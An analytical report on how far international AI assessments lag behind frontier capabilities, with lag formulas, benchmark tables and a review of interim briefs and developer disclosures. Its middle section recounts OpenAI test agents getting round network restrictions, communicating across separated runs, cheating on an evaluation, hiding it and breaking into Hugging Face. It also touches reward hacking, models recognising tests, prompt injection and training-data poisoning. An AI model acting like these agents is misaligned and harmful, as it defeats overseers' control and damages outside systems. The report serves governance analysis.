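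The 2026 edition also has a table of things that AI could not do, according to most experts, such as solving mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. Seven months later, OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Other entries held up better. In July, the UN panel still listed factual accuracy, work with physical systems and projects with many steps among AI's weaknesses, and found that models were weaker in most languages than in English.

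### The UN panel's figures

The UN panel's benchmark scores were one or two months old at publication. Their exact age is unclear because the data on the panel's chart is dated to May 2026 in one heading and April in another. The panel reports that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, or 2.3 percentage points a month. At that rate, the best model would have scored between 47% and 50% on 1 July. The delay makes little difference to the other two scores, about 95% for GPQA Diamond and 88% for FrontierMath, because neither has much room left to rise.

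The panel's FrontierMath figures start at 19% in January 2025, although OpenAI had claimed 25% for o3 the month before. The panel took its numbers from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. Epoch's series apparently leaves out OpenAI's own result for o3, which was then unreleased. Reports with different rules for which scores to include can therefore differ by several percentage points for the same month.

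The panel covers Claude Mythos Preview in some detail, using Anthropic's report of 7 April. It describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel does not mention Claude Fable 5, whose system card Anthropic published on 9 June, or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June.

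The panel is further behind on time horizons. It says the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, but it doesn't give the current length. If that rate continues, the panel writes, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers "days or weeks". METR had published its estimate for Mythos Preview on 8 May, more than seven weeks earlier. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, the estimate was roughly 16 hours, or two working days. METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy, but its best estimate was that the model could already complete tasks of this length about half the time.

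The highest mark on the panel's chart of time horizons is four hours, and the highest on its chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index is 150, which is GPT-5's score. Models had reached both levels by the end of 2025. So a report dated July 2026 contains benchmark scores from the spring, an account of Mythos Preview from April, and trend charts that seem to stop around December 2025.

Some of the UN panel's evidence is older still. The panel cites a finding from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, that AI agents did better than people at two-hour tasks and worse at eight-hour ones. The 2026 safety report cites the same result, and METR was already using RE-Bench in March 2025. The panel does warn that models have improved since, so the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". A similar warning next to the trend charts would have helped.

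### Converting months into capability

A delay in months does not tell an official how much has changed. If time horizons double at a steady rate, a simple formula converts one into the other:

factor = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

The lag here is the report's age when someone reads it, and the factor is how many times longer a task the best model can do by then. If the lag is 12 months and the doubling time is four months, the task length doubles three times, so the factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the report gives a time horizon of two hours, the best models could do 16-hour tasks by the time someone reads the report.

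| Doubling time | Basis | Factor after 2 months | Factor after 12 months | Factor after 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's estimate for models since 2024 | 1.6 | 17 | 28 |
| 4 months | Lower end of the UN panel's range | 1.4 | 8 | 11 |
| 7 months | METR's original estimate, used in the 2026 safety report | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4 |

The safety report came out roughly two months after its evidence cut-off, so its evidence is about fourteen months old when the next edition appears a year later. The choice of doubling time hardly matters for a new report, because all three doubling times give growth factors between 1.2 and 1.6 since the cut-off. By the end of the report's year, the growth the reader has missed is a factor of 4 or 28, depending on the doubling time.

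Whatever the doubling time, a report falls behind mostly after publication. The number of doublings is the lag divided by the doubling time, so the twelve months that officials use a report bring six times as many doublings as the two months of review and production. With a four-month doubling time, publishing on the day of the cut-off would reduce the final factor from 11 to 8. Replacing the report six months after publication would instead reduce it to 4.

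METR's measurements from February 2026 onward fit this pattern. GPT-5, the likely source of the safety report's figure, has a time horizon of about three hours under METR's current method, which all the values here use. On publication day, the longest time horizon METR had measured was Opus 4.5's, at 4.9 hours, or 1.6 times GPT-5's. METR added GPT-5.2 the next day, at 5.9 hours, and Opus 4.6 on 20 February, at 12 hours. On 8 May it added Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours, more than five times GPT-5's time horizon. The report was therefore about 0.7 doublings behind at publication and 2.4 doublings behind three months later.

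The lag in the formula should be the age of the model tested, which is often greater than the time since the cut-off. For the safety report's time horizon, the lag starts at GPT-5's release in August 2025, six months before Opus 4.6 came out. Over those six months, the formula predicts a factor of 4.2 with a doubling time of 89 days, 2.8 with four months and 1.8 with seven. The observed factor was 4, which best fits the fastest rate. But METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from about 1.8 to 20, so this one comparison cannot rule out any of the three rates.

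### Checking against the Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks, so it provides a check that does not depend on METR's tasks alone. According to the UN panel's chart, the best score has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before then. Epoch's later estimate, from September 2026, is 14 points a year.

The frontier advances 14 to 15 points a year, or about 2.5 points in two months, so the safety report is roughly a fifth of a model generation behind when it comes out (a generation is about 12 points). After twelve months it is 14 to 15 points behind, or a little more than one generation. On both the index and the time horizons, the lag from the delay before publication is small compared with the lag that builds up afterwards.

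The two measures agree less well on how much progress has sped up. On the panel's charts, the index has risen nearly 90% faster since April 2024. METR's doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 from October 2024, which makes progress a little over 40% faster. The relationship between the measures has also changed, with one doubling of the time horizon matching about 4.5 points on the index before the speed-up and 5.9 after it. An official can therefore use the index to estimate that a year-old report is about one generation out of date, but not to work out whether time horizons have grown by a factor of 3 or 17.

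### How far to trust the factors

METR's test is running out of hard tasks. METR states that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set, and Mythos Preview is already at that level. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the other times are estimates. According to Metavert, as of early October 2026 METR had logged no update to its page since 8 May. An official reading the February report that autumn would not have found a current time horizon on that page to replace the one in the report.

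Even when the test works, METR measures only some models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It names Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. The longest published time horizon can therefore be shorter than that of the best available model, and a report that looks current against METR's list may still lag behind the frontier.

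Figures from different dates are also hard to compare. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method for fitting curves, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes in January to 4.9 hours, or about 294 minutes. The change is small compared with the confidence interval, but it is large enough to distort calculations that mix values from before and after the correction. The 89-day doubling time comes from the January figures. If the correction lowered estimates for recent models more than for older ones, the true doubling time is somewhat longer and the factor of 17 is too high.

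It may also be too low, because recent progress seems to have been faster than the trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a study METR carried out at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and results for unreleased models. Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from 4.6 months to 2.4. A report whose evidence was twelve months old would then be behind by a factor of about 31, rather than 6.

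That calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The study covers one company and tasks that are easy to check, and METR says that the index may exaggerate the real improvement and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before the study came out. The study does suggest that outsiders may notice a change of pace late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had stayed the same apart from one step up at Mythos. Adding the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

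Naam takes the opposite view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that everyday work is messier than METR's tasks and that AI can handle only much shorter stretches of it. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

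Both findings could be right. METR looked at well-defined tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at ordinary research work at other companies and had little data from Anthropic. The factors in the table above describe performance on tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between such tests and real use, and cite a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex coding tasks, although the programmers believed it was helping them. The February report is therefore probably much less out of date on jobs and productivity than a factor of 8 or 17 suggests. The benchmark trend is the safer guide to what a model could do at its best in the hands of a capable attacker.

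A smooth rate also hides sudden jumps in particular skills, such as solving problems without writing out the intermediate steps. Using data up to April 2026, researchers who measure this skill predicted that models could pass the level of problems that take people seven minutes by 2028, and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every problem in the test set, but even the low end is above the level predicted for 2028, only five months after the forecast's data ended. The skill matters for oversight because the UN panel counts reading a model's written reasoning among the promising ways to look for hidden dangerous behaviour, and inspectors have less to read when a model needs to write less down.

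Cyber attack is a more serious case. One of the 2026 safety report's main pieces of evidence was a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Nine weeks after the report came out, Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, where an agent must reproduce known flaws in real programs, the newest models scored 83.1%, according to the UN panel, compared with 66.6% for the previous generation and 22.6% a year earlier. The effect outside the laboratory was larger. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025, and 423 in April 2026 with the help of the new models. The panel calls this a surge of 1,000%, but by its own numbers the April figure was 14 to 21 times the monthly figure for 2025. With a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a factor of only 1.4 for the nine weeks between the safety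 report and Anthropic's results.

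## How much interim updates and thematic briefs shorten the delay

The safety report's team and the UN panel both publish shorter documents between their main reports, which give officials evidence on the subjects they cover months before the next full report would. The safety report's two key updates of 2025 came out 16 and 10 weeks before the next full report, and the UN panel published its first thematic brief 10 weeks after the incident it examines. But most subjects get no update in a given year, and the safety report's team appears to have issued none since February 2026.

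### Why the safety report's authors added updates

The UK government published the first key update on 15 October 2025. In the foreword, Bengio writes that AI is "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". He adds that the field can change significantly in a few months, or sometimes a few weeks.

Bengio and his lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, gave a further reason for interim updates in an essay that day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the January 2025 edition appeared, reasoning models such as o1 were new and their implications uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day and no longer found them remarkable. The three writers argue that people get used to each advance so quickly that they lose sight of how fast AI is improving. A report that compares January's figures with October's helps to correct for that.

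The October update covers AI capabilities and what they mean for biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs and human oversight of AI. It has about 20 pages before the references and 18 writers, compared with more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out on 25 November. It has 13 writers and uses sources up to that autumn. It covers how developers guard their models against misuse, and how companies and governments manage the risks.

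The newest test results in the October update date from August 2025, about two months before publication. The full 2026 edition also came out two months after its evidence cut-off, so the update's shorter format did not make the evidence newer. One headline figure was already out of date when the update came out. The update gives the best models a score of over 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software engineering problems. The press release, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), notes that the score had passed 70% since the team finalised the text.

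Both updates went to the safety report's Expert Advisory Panel for technical feedback. The panel had members from 30 countries at the time. The October update also credits five other people for comments, and the November update credits three. The opening credits do not list the company and civil society reviewers who comment on a full edition. However, *First key update* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names four Australian civil society and industry organisations as contributors to the October update. The updates probably had less outside review than a full edition, but it is hard to tell how much less.

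### What changed after January 2025

The table combines figures from the October update and the essay.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in the update or essay |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 5% at the start of 2025 | About 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 40% in late 2024 | Over 60% |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 18 minutes a year earlier | Over two hours |
| GPQA Diamond | About 75% in December 2024 | 85% |
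| FrontierMath | About 10% at the start of 2025 | About 25% |
| Reproducing known software flaws at the first attempt | Under 10% at the start of 2025 | Almost 30% |

The size of the gain on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath depends on the starting point. OpenAI had reported scores of 88% and 25% for o3 in December 2024, and the best results were no higher by October 2025. The essay's lower starting figures apparently leave out o3, which was still an internal model at the time. Part of the apparent progress during 2025 is therefore the public getting access to abilities that OpenAI already had.

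The October update also reports that gains in 2025 came largely from teaching models to reason and giving them more computing power when they answer, whereas earlier gains had come mostly from training larger models. This matters for any government that uses the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate.

The evidence on biological weapons had also grown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a model with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that it would help someone make such a weapon. In one study, models did better than 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Bengio's team still calls the evidence limited and contested, since many of the studies lack peer review or independent replication. Several laboratory studies had also found that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently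 in it, which makes all such test results harder to interpret. The team found that AI had little overall effect on jobs, despite its wide use.

The November update reports that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Developers had become better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that gets round its safeguards, but attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in a model. Their chart of prompt injection ends with models from July 2025, four months before publication.

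### Eight months without an update

The first update came 259 days after the January 2025 edition, the second came 41 days later, and the next full edition came 70 days after that. The team published nothing new for eight and a half months, then released three documents in under four months.

The November update also came out only five days before the evidence cut-off for the 2026 edition. The two updates gave readers parts of the 2026 edition early but did little to keep the 2025 edition current while officials were using it. The October update already included the time horizon of just over two hours that the 2026 edition gives for the most capable systems. It also included the cyber competition in which an AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities, which the update describes as synthetic. Officials who read the October update had both findings 111 days before the 2026 edition came out.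 They waited longer for an assessment of the questions DeepSeek-R1 had raised in January 2025 about models anyone can download. The November update discussed the safeguards for such models ten months after R1's release.

The timing probably suited the writers, who planned the 2026 edition until July 2025 and could then publish material as they drafted it. For readers, an even spacing would have been better. Suppose that full editions come out every 12 months, and that every edition and update rests on evidence two months old when it appears. With n updates at equal intervals, the evidence that a reader has to hand is on average this old:

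average age in months = 2 + 12 ÷ (2 × (n + 1))

The last column of the table converts the greatest age into growth in time horizons, assuming that they double every four months.

| Capability updates in a 12-month cycle | Average age of evidence | Greatest age | Growth missed at the greatest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 14 months | Factor of 11 |
| One after 8.5 months, as in 2025 | 5.5 months | 10.5 months | Factor of 6 |
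| One after 6 months | 5 months | 8 months | Factor of 4 |
| Two, after 4 and 8 months | 4 months | 6 months | Factor of 3 |

The 2025 schedule counts as one update here because only the October update covered capabilities. That update reduced the average age by almost a third. Two evenly spaced capability updates would have halved it without faster writing or review. A third update would reduce it by only another two weeks.

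No key update appears to have followed the February 2026 edition. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted only the two from 2025 when it revised its page on 1 June 2026, and there was no sign of another by the end of November. Both updates had been published by the same point in the previous cycle. An official who relied only on the series at the end of November 2026 was using evidence that the team had stopped collecting a year earlier.

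### The UN panel's first brief

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised to update its preliminary report during the year, with thematic briefs on developments "as they arise". One such development occurred that month, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The panel describes the events on the web page for its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated on a test, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. According to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*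 (Sherman, 2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and another that was "even more capable", and so apparently still internal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach ended |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents start to communicate through an internal software tool | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 3 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | 8 |
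| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | 44 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 70 |

Hugging Face attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" in its first disclosure, which Hendrix (2026) quotes in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. The detailed evidence took longer. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, according to Pacifici's summary of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

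The detailed reports took 44 of the 70 days to become public, and the panel needed only 26 more. That is fast for forty people who work by consensus. If the panel had saved the incident for its first comprehensive report, governments would have waited until May 2027, about ten months after the breach. A safety report on the previous cycle's schedule would come out in early February 2027, nearly seven months after the breach.

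The delay looks longer when counted from the first signs of the behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes agents unexpectedly using the internal tool in May, at least 113 days before the brief. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, people took more than two months to discover what the agents were doing, and did so largely by accident. No assessor could have shortened the delay before that discovery.

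### What the panel took from others and what it added

The panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, and did not investigate the breach itself. The most striking numbers in coverage of the brief, such as the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, were already in METR's report. An official who had read the August reports would have learned little from the brief about what happened.

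The panel added an interpretation of the incident. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. Bengio names three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He believes all three came together in this incident. The members also explain how training can produce such goals. A model may learn to exploit flaws in how its work is scored (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

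The panel distinguishes AI systems that pursue the wrong goal from those that give wrong answers because they lack knowledge. Systems that lack knowledge will usually improve as they become more capable, but systems that pursue the wrong goal may become more dangerous because they get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel puts the breach in the wrong-goal category because the agents pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned", which was to cheat on the evaluation and conceal the evidence.

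Social Europe's essay gives the opposite interpretation of the same events. Between 30% and 40% of the test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, but the agents found a way to produce the right answers. They assumed that a scorer would check how they had done it. About 1,200 agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked and to hide their cheating, though no such scorer existed. On this account, the agents had no goals of their own and were using forbidden means to complete the task OpenAI had set.

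The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a system that breaks the rules to finish its task has acquired a new goal or only pursued its original one too far. The essay's test for agency is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values, which is hard to reconcile with the minority of agents that refused to take part and called it "unethical". The answer affects where governments should look for a remedy. If training produces unwanted goals, regulators need to examine how companies train agents. If the agents only took their instructions too far, the responsibility lies with whoever set the task and the limits.

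The panel is more cautious about the future than about the incident, and it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It concludes that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones.

### What the panel gave up for speed

The panel was right not to publish much earlier, because a brief in late July could have merged separate incidents or attributed an incident to the wrong model. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) records several changes to OpenAI's public account before the technical report came out. OpenAI added that there had been limited use of four accounts on outside services. It later clarified that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the company Irregular were separate, and that its Astra model was not involved.

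Dubach does not consider such corrections a failure if the organisation dates them and does not change its claims silently. The panel has adopted a similar rule. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post later versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below. Officials who cite the brief should therefore give the version and date.

In UN usage, "unedited" means that editors have not yet gone over the language, and it has no bearing on scientific review. The panel's web page gives the brief's title in two different forms, and the press release prints one sentence of a member's quotation twice, which are small signs of haste. The lack of any mention of outside reviewers is more serious. UN officials do not review the findings either, which protects the members from political pressure but leaves them as the only people known to have checked the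 text. The safety report's updates at least went to experts nominated by 30 governments.

More review might have raised objections like those of Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, published two weeks after the brief. They question the panel's choice of case, its framing, its proposed solution and its transparency. They mainly object that the panel treats the breach primarily as a failure of the model, when they see it as a failure of oversight by the company. They argue that this turns corporate misconduct into a technical problem and sidelines corporate liability, a remedy that already exists.

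They are right about the emphasis, since the panel calls the lapses in basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" and the agents' goals the more serious concern. But the panel also addresses the company's part, listing failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It looks beyond technical fixes too, reviewing incident reporting and independent scrutiny in fields such as aviation. If Tucker and colleagues are correct, its silence on liability is harder to defend in a document for governments, which can change liability law more easily than training methods.

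A body that reacts to events depends on which events become public. The panel could study this case because agents broke into another company, that company disclosed the breach within days, and OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. A dangerous capability that stays inside a company and harms nobody leads to no such disclosure or investigation. Thematic briefs can therefore cover visible failures quickly without shortening the publication lag for an internal model that behaves well. One incident is also weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, and the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

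Quick publication also left the press to summarise the findings. The panel made no recommendations and offered other industries' practices only as possible options. Yet *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a report by the UN's own news service carried by Global Issues, presented the findings as a demand. Journalists had some grounds for this, because panel member Qinghua Lu states in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". But that was one member's view, and a minister who saw only the headline could have mistaken it for the agreed position of all forty members.

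### What states gained from an early reading

The case for speed depends on when governments make decisions. The panel published its brief as leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. That same Monday, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They also indicated that the world needs an independent supervisory body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres issued a statement supporting the brief within hours of its publication. Two days later, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. A more complete report in May 2027 would have come about eight months after these events.

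None of this shows that the brief changed what states did. Diplomats normally agree on the text of a declaration before the day they adopt it, and the Finnish president and Norwegian prime minister led this one. The brief may have given the signatories a scientific text to cite, but it is very unlikely to have persuaded them.

The brief's value is easier to see for governments that have no AI institute. Before 21 September they could read a technical report by the company responsible, an investigation by two American organisations, or the news. The brief gave them an interpretation by forty experts from all regions, few of whom had any reason to protect OpenAI. For that purpose, 26 days of extra delay was a small drawback. The trade-off is better for the account of the incident, which anyone can check against the August reports, than for the broader claim about how training produces goals.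 Outside reviewers would have tested that claim hardest, and governments could have waited a few months for a reviewed version without missing a vote.

### The second brief

The panel's second brief, on how countries can build their capacity to use AI, came out two months after the first. The UN Innovation Network dates its summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, to 20 November. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) puts the release two days later, on the eve of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. The panel seems to have timed the brief to the summit rather than to a new development in AI.

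The panel's main finding is that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt downloadable models, or develop narrower ones for specific tasks, which have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Data gets the least funding, although it is the resource countries can reuse most. The panel also warns that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little training data. It suggests that countries test systems using questions developed with native speakers.

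A few months' delay matters less for advice of this kind. A country that needs better data and trained staff will still need them after the next frontier model comes out. The finding about languages could change sooner if developers improve their models, but a government can check it with its own tests.

By late November, the panel had published two briefs in the five months since its preliminary report. It had mentioned child safety and the environment as possible subjects but had not yet published a brief on either. Neither published brief covers the general capabilities of frontier models, so an official who wanted newer figures than those in the July report had to look in the developers' own documents.

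## What developers' own disclosures add, and what they leave out

Developers usually publish their test results for a new model on the day they release it, while academics take months. Some of these disclosures also describe internal models, which outsiders cannot study without the company's help. They are the most current public evidence of what the newest models can do, but they are a poor guide to what has gone wrong. Between April and June 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems, and the public knew about none of these cases when the UN panel published its report on 1 July.

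### What companies publish

| Disclosure | Contents | Timing | Does it cover internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's tests of one model's abilities, safeguards and behaviour | Usually on release day | Only if the developer chooses, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Risk report | An argument, under the company's safety framework, about how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm | Periodically, with or without a release | Yes, at Anthropic |
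| Post about internal work | Incidents, training plans or results from unreleased models | Whenever the company likes | Yes, on subjects the company picks |
| Measure of AI use in the company's own work | The share of code that AI writes, or an estimate of how much it speeds up research | Irregularly, sometimes at a product launch | Yes, but seldom model by model |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a rare public document about an internal model. It concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company describes how it reviews a model before staff may use it, how it monitors that use, and where the monitoring falls short. The headline of SiliconANGLE's article, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), refers to alignment, which is whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

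A system card mainly lists results, whereas Anthropic presents its risk report as a series of claims, so an assessor can accept one and reject another. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that its safeguards would probably limit a catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is hard to count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

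The numbering of unreleased models makes them hard to follow. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November, is a variant of Model 3, and METR's study of research inside the company refers to Model 4. METR also tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. An assessor who read only the released model's card would therefore have underestimated what the company already had.

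Developers' posts about their internal work sometimes answer questions that no other source can. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. He said Anthropic was using the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can rarely date the start of training. Here they can infer that Anthropic's next frontier model did not yet exist in December, though only from the company's own account.

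Company measures of AI use are easy to misread. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. Anthropic put its own share at 90% in November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), which says the company uses its own work as a showcase for Claude. Neither number measures how much AI speeds up research, because staff still have to decide what to build and check whether it works.

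A UN report also turned Pichai's promotional figure for Google into a claim about the whole industry. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that "AI developers" reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, citing Pichai's post for Google's cloud computing conference.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, the day the model launched. Its executive summary, the part an official is most likely to read, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. Anthropic rates help with chemical and biological weapons on two levels, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones.

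| Subject | What an assessor could learn | What an assessor could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 but not CB-2, and found it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1 | Which test result would have led to a CB-2 rating |
| AI research | The model is at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 and far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Whether AI speeds up the company's work by a factor just under two, since Anthropic rules out only a sustained doubling |
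| Cyberattack | It equals or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test that Anthropic reports | Whether Anthropic ran other tests and left them out |
| Alignment | Anthropic considers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low | The reasoning, for which Anthropic refers to its August risk report, written before the launch |
| Work as an agent | Without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested | How often the product itself refuses such requests |
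| Internal models | How it compares with Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | How far Anthropic's unreleased models are ahead of it |

Several of these results are unflattering. Besides the low refusal rate, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking people and about influence operations, though better in those about biological weapons. The company had no commercial reason to invent these weaknesses, so an assessor can trust them more readily than the reassuring results. But they come from the company's own tests, which may understate how serious the weaknesses are.

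The missing CB-2 threshold became a bigger problem with the next model. For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic asked teams of specialists to work on difficult biology and materials problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided against CB-2. The blogger thezvi agrees with the decision but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed it. Without that explanation, an official can see that the number has risen but not how close it is to the limit.

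He disagrees more sharply about AI research. A few days before the card was published, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, and he thinks this makes it impossible for the company to say with confidence that its internal use of AI stays below the threshold. He is right that it can't be confident, because METR's range includes a doubling. But the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which concerns acceleration caused by AI. More staff or computing power could explain part of the faster progress.

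A system card can change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first stated that the company had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. In a correction dated 24 November, Anthropic said it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The reported scores still stood because they came from a separate set of questions on which the model had not trained.

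Later corrections were mostly smaller. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and narrowed its description of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match what it had originally promised. It published the accompanying report on sabotage risk on 10 February, five days after the model's release. The company also corrected several figures that named the wrong model in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two days after issuing it. Anthropic lists such changes at the front of each card, so readers can trace them, but a report that took a number on release day will still contain the old one.

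### What the law requires and who reads the results

Three laws make some of these voluntary disclosures mandatory. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, and companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to large developers of frontier models. All three laws distinguish between what a company must publish and what it must tell officials.

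| Law | Applies from | Public | For officials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025 | A summary of the training data; a summary of the safety framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk | Technical documentation on request; full model reports; reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The company's safety framework; a transparency report for each new frontier model it deploys | Summaries of the risk from internal use, about every three months; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
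| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Information about the company's safety protocols | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |

An international panel can cite only the third column. This limit matters most for models that companies keep internal. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when the company makes it available to others, so a model kept inside the company requires no transparency report. Instead, the company sends a summary of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts that summary from public records requests. A few state officials may therefore know more about a company's strongest model than the forty experts on the UN panel.

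In Europe, a company that follows the code gives the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each of its most capable models around the time the model enters the market. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a model the company never releases, because most of the duties depend on placing a model on the EU market.

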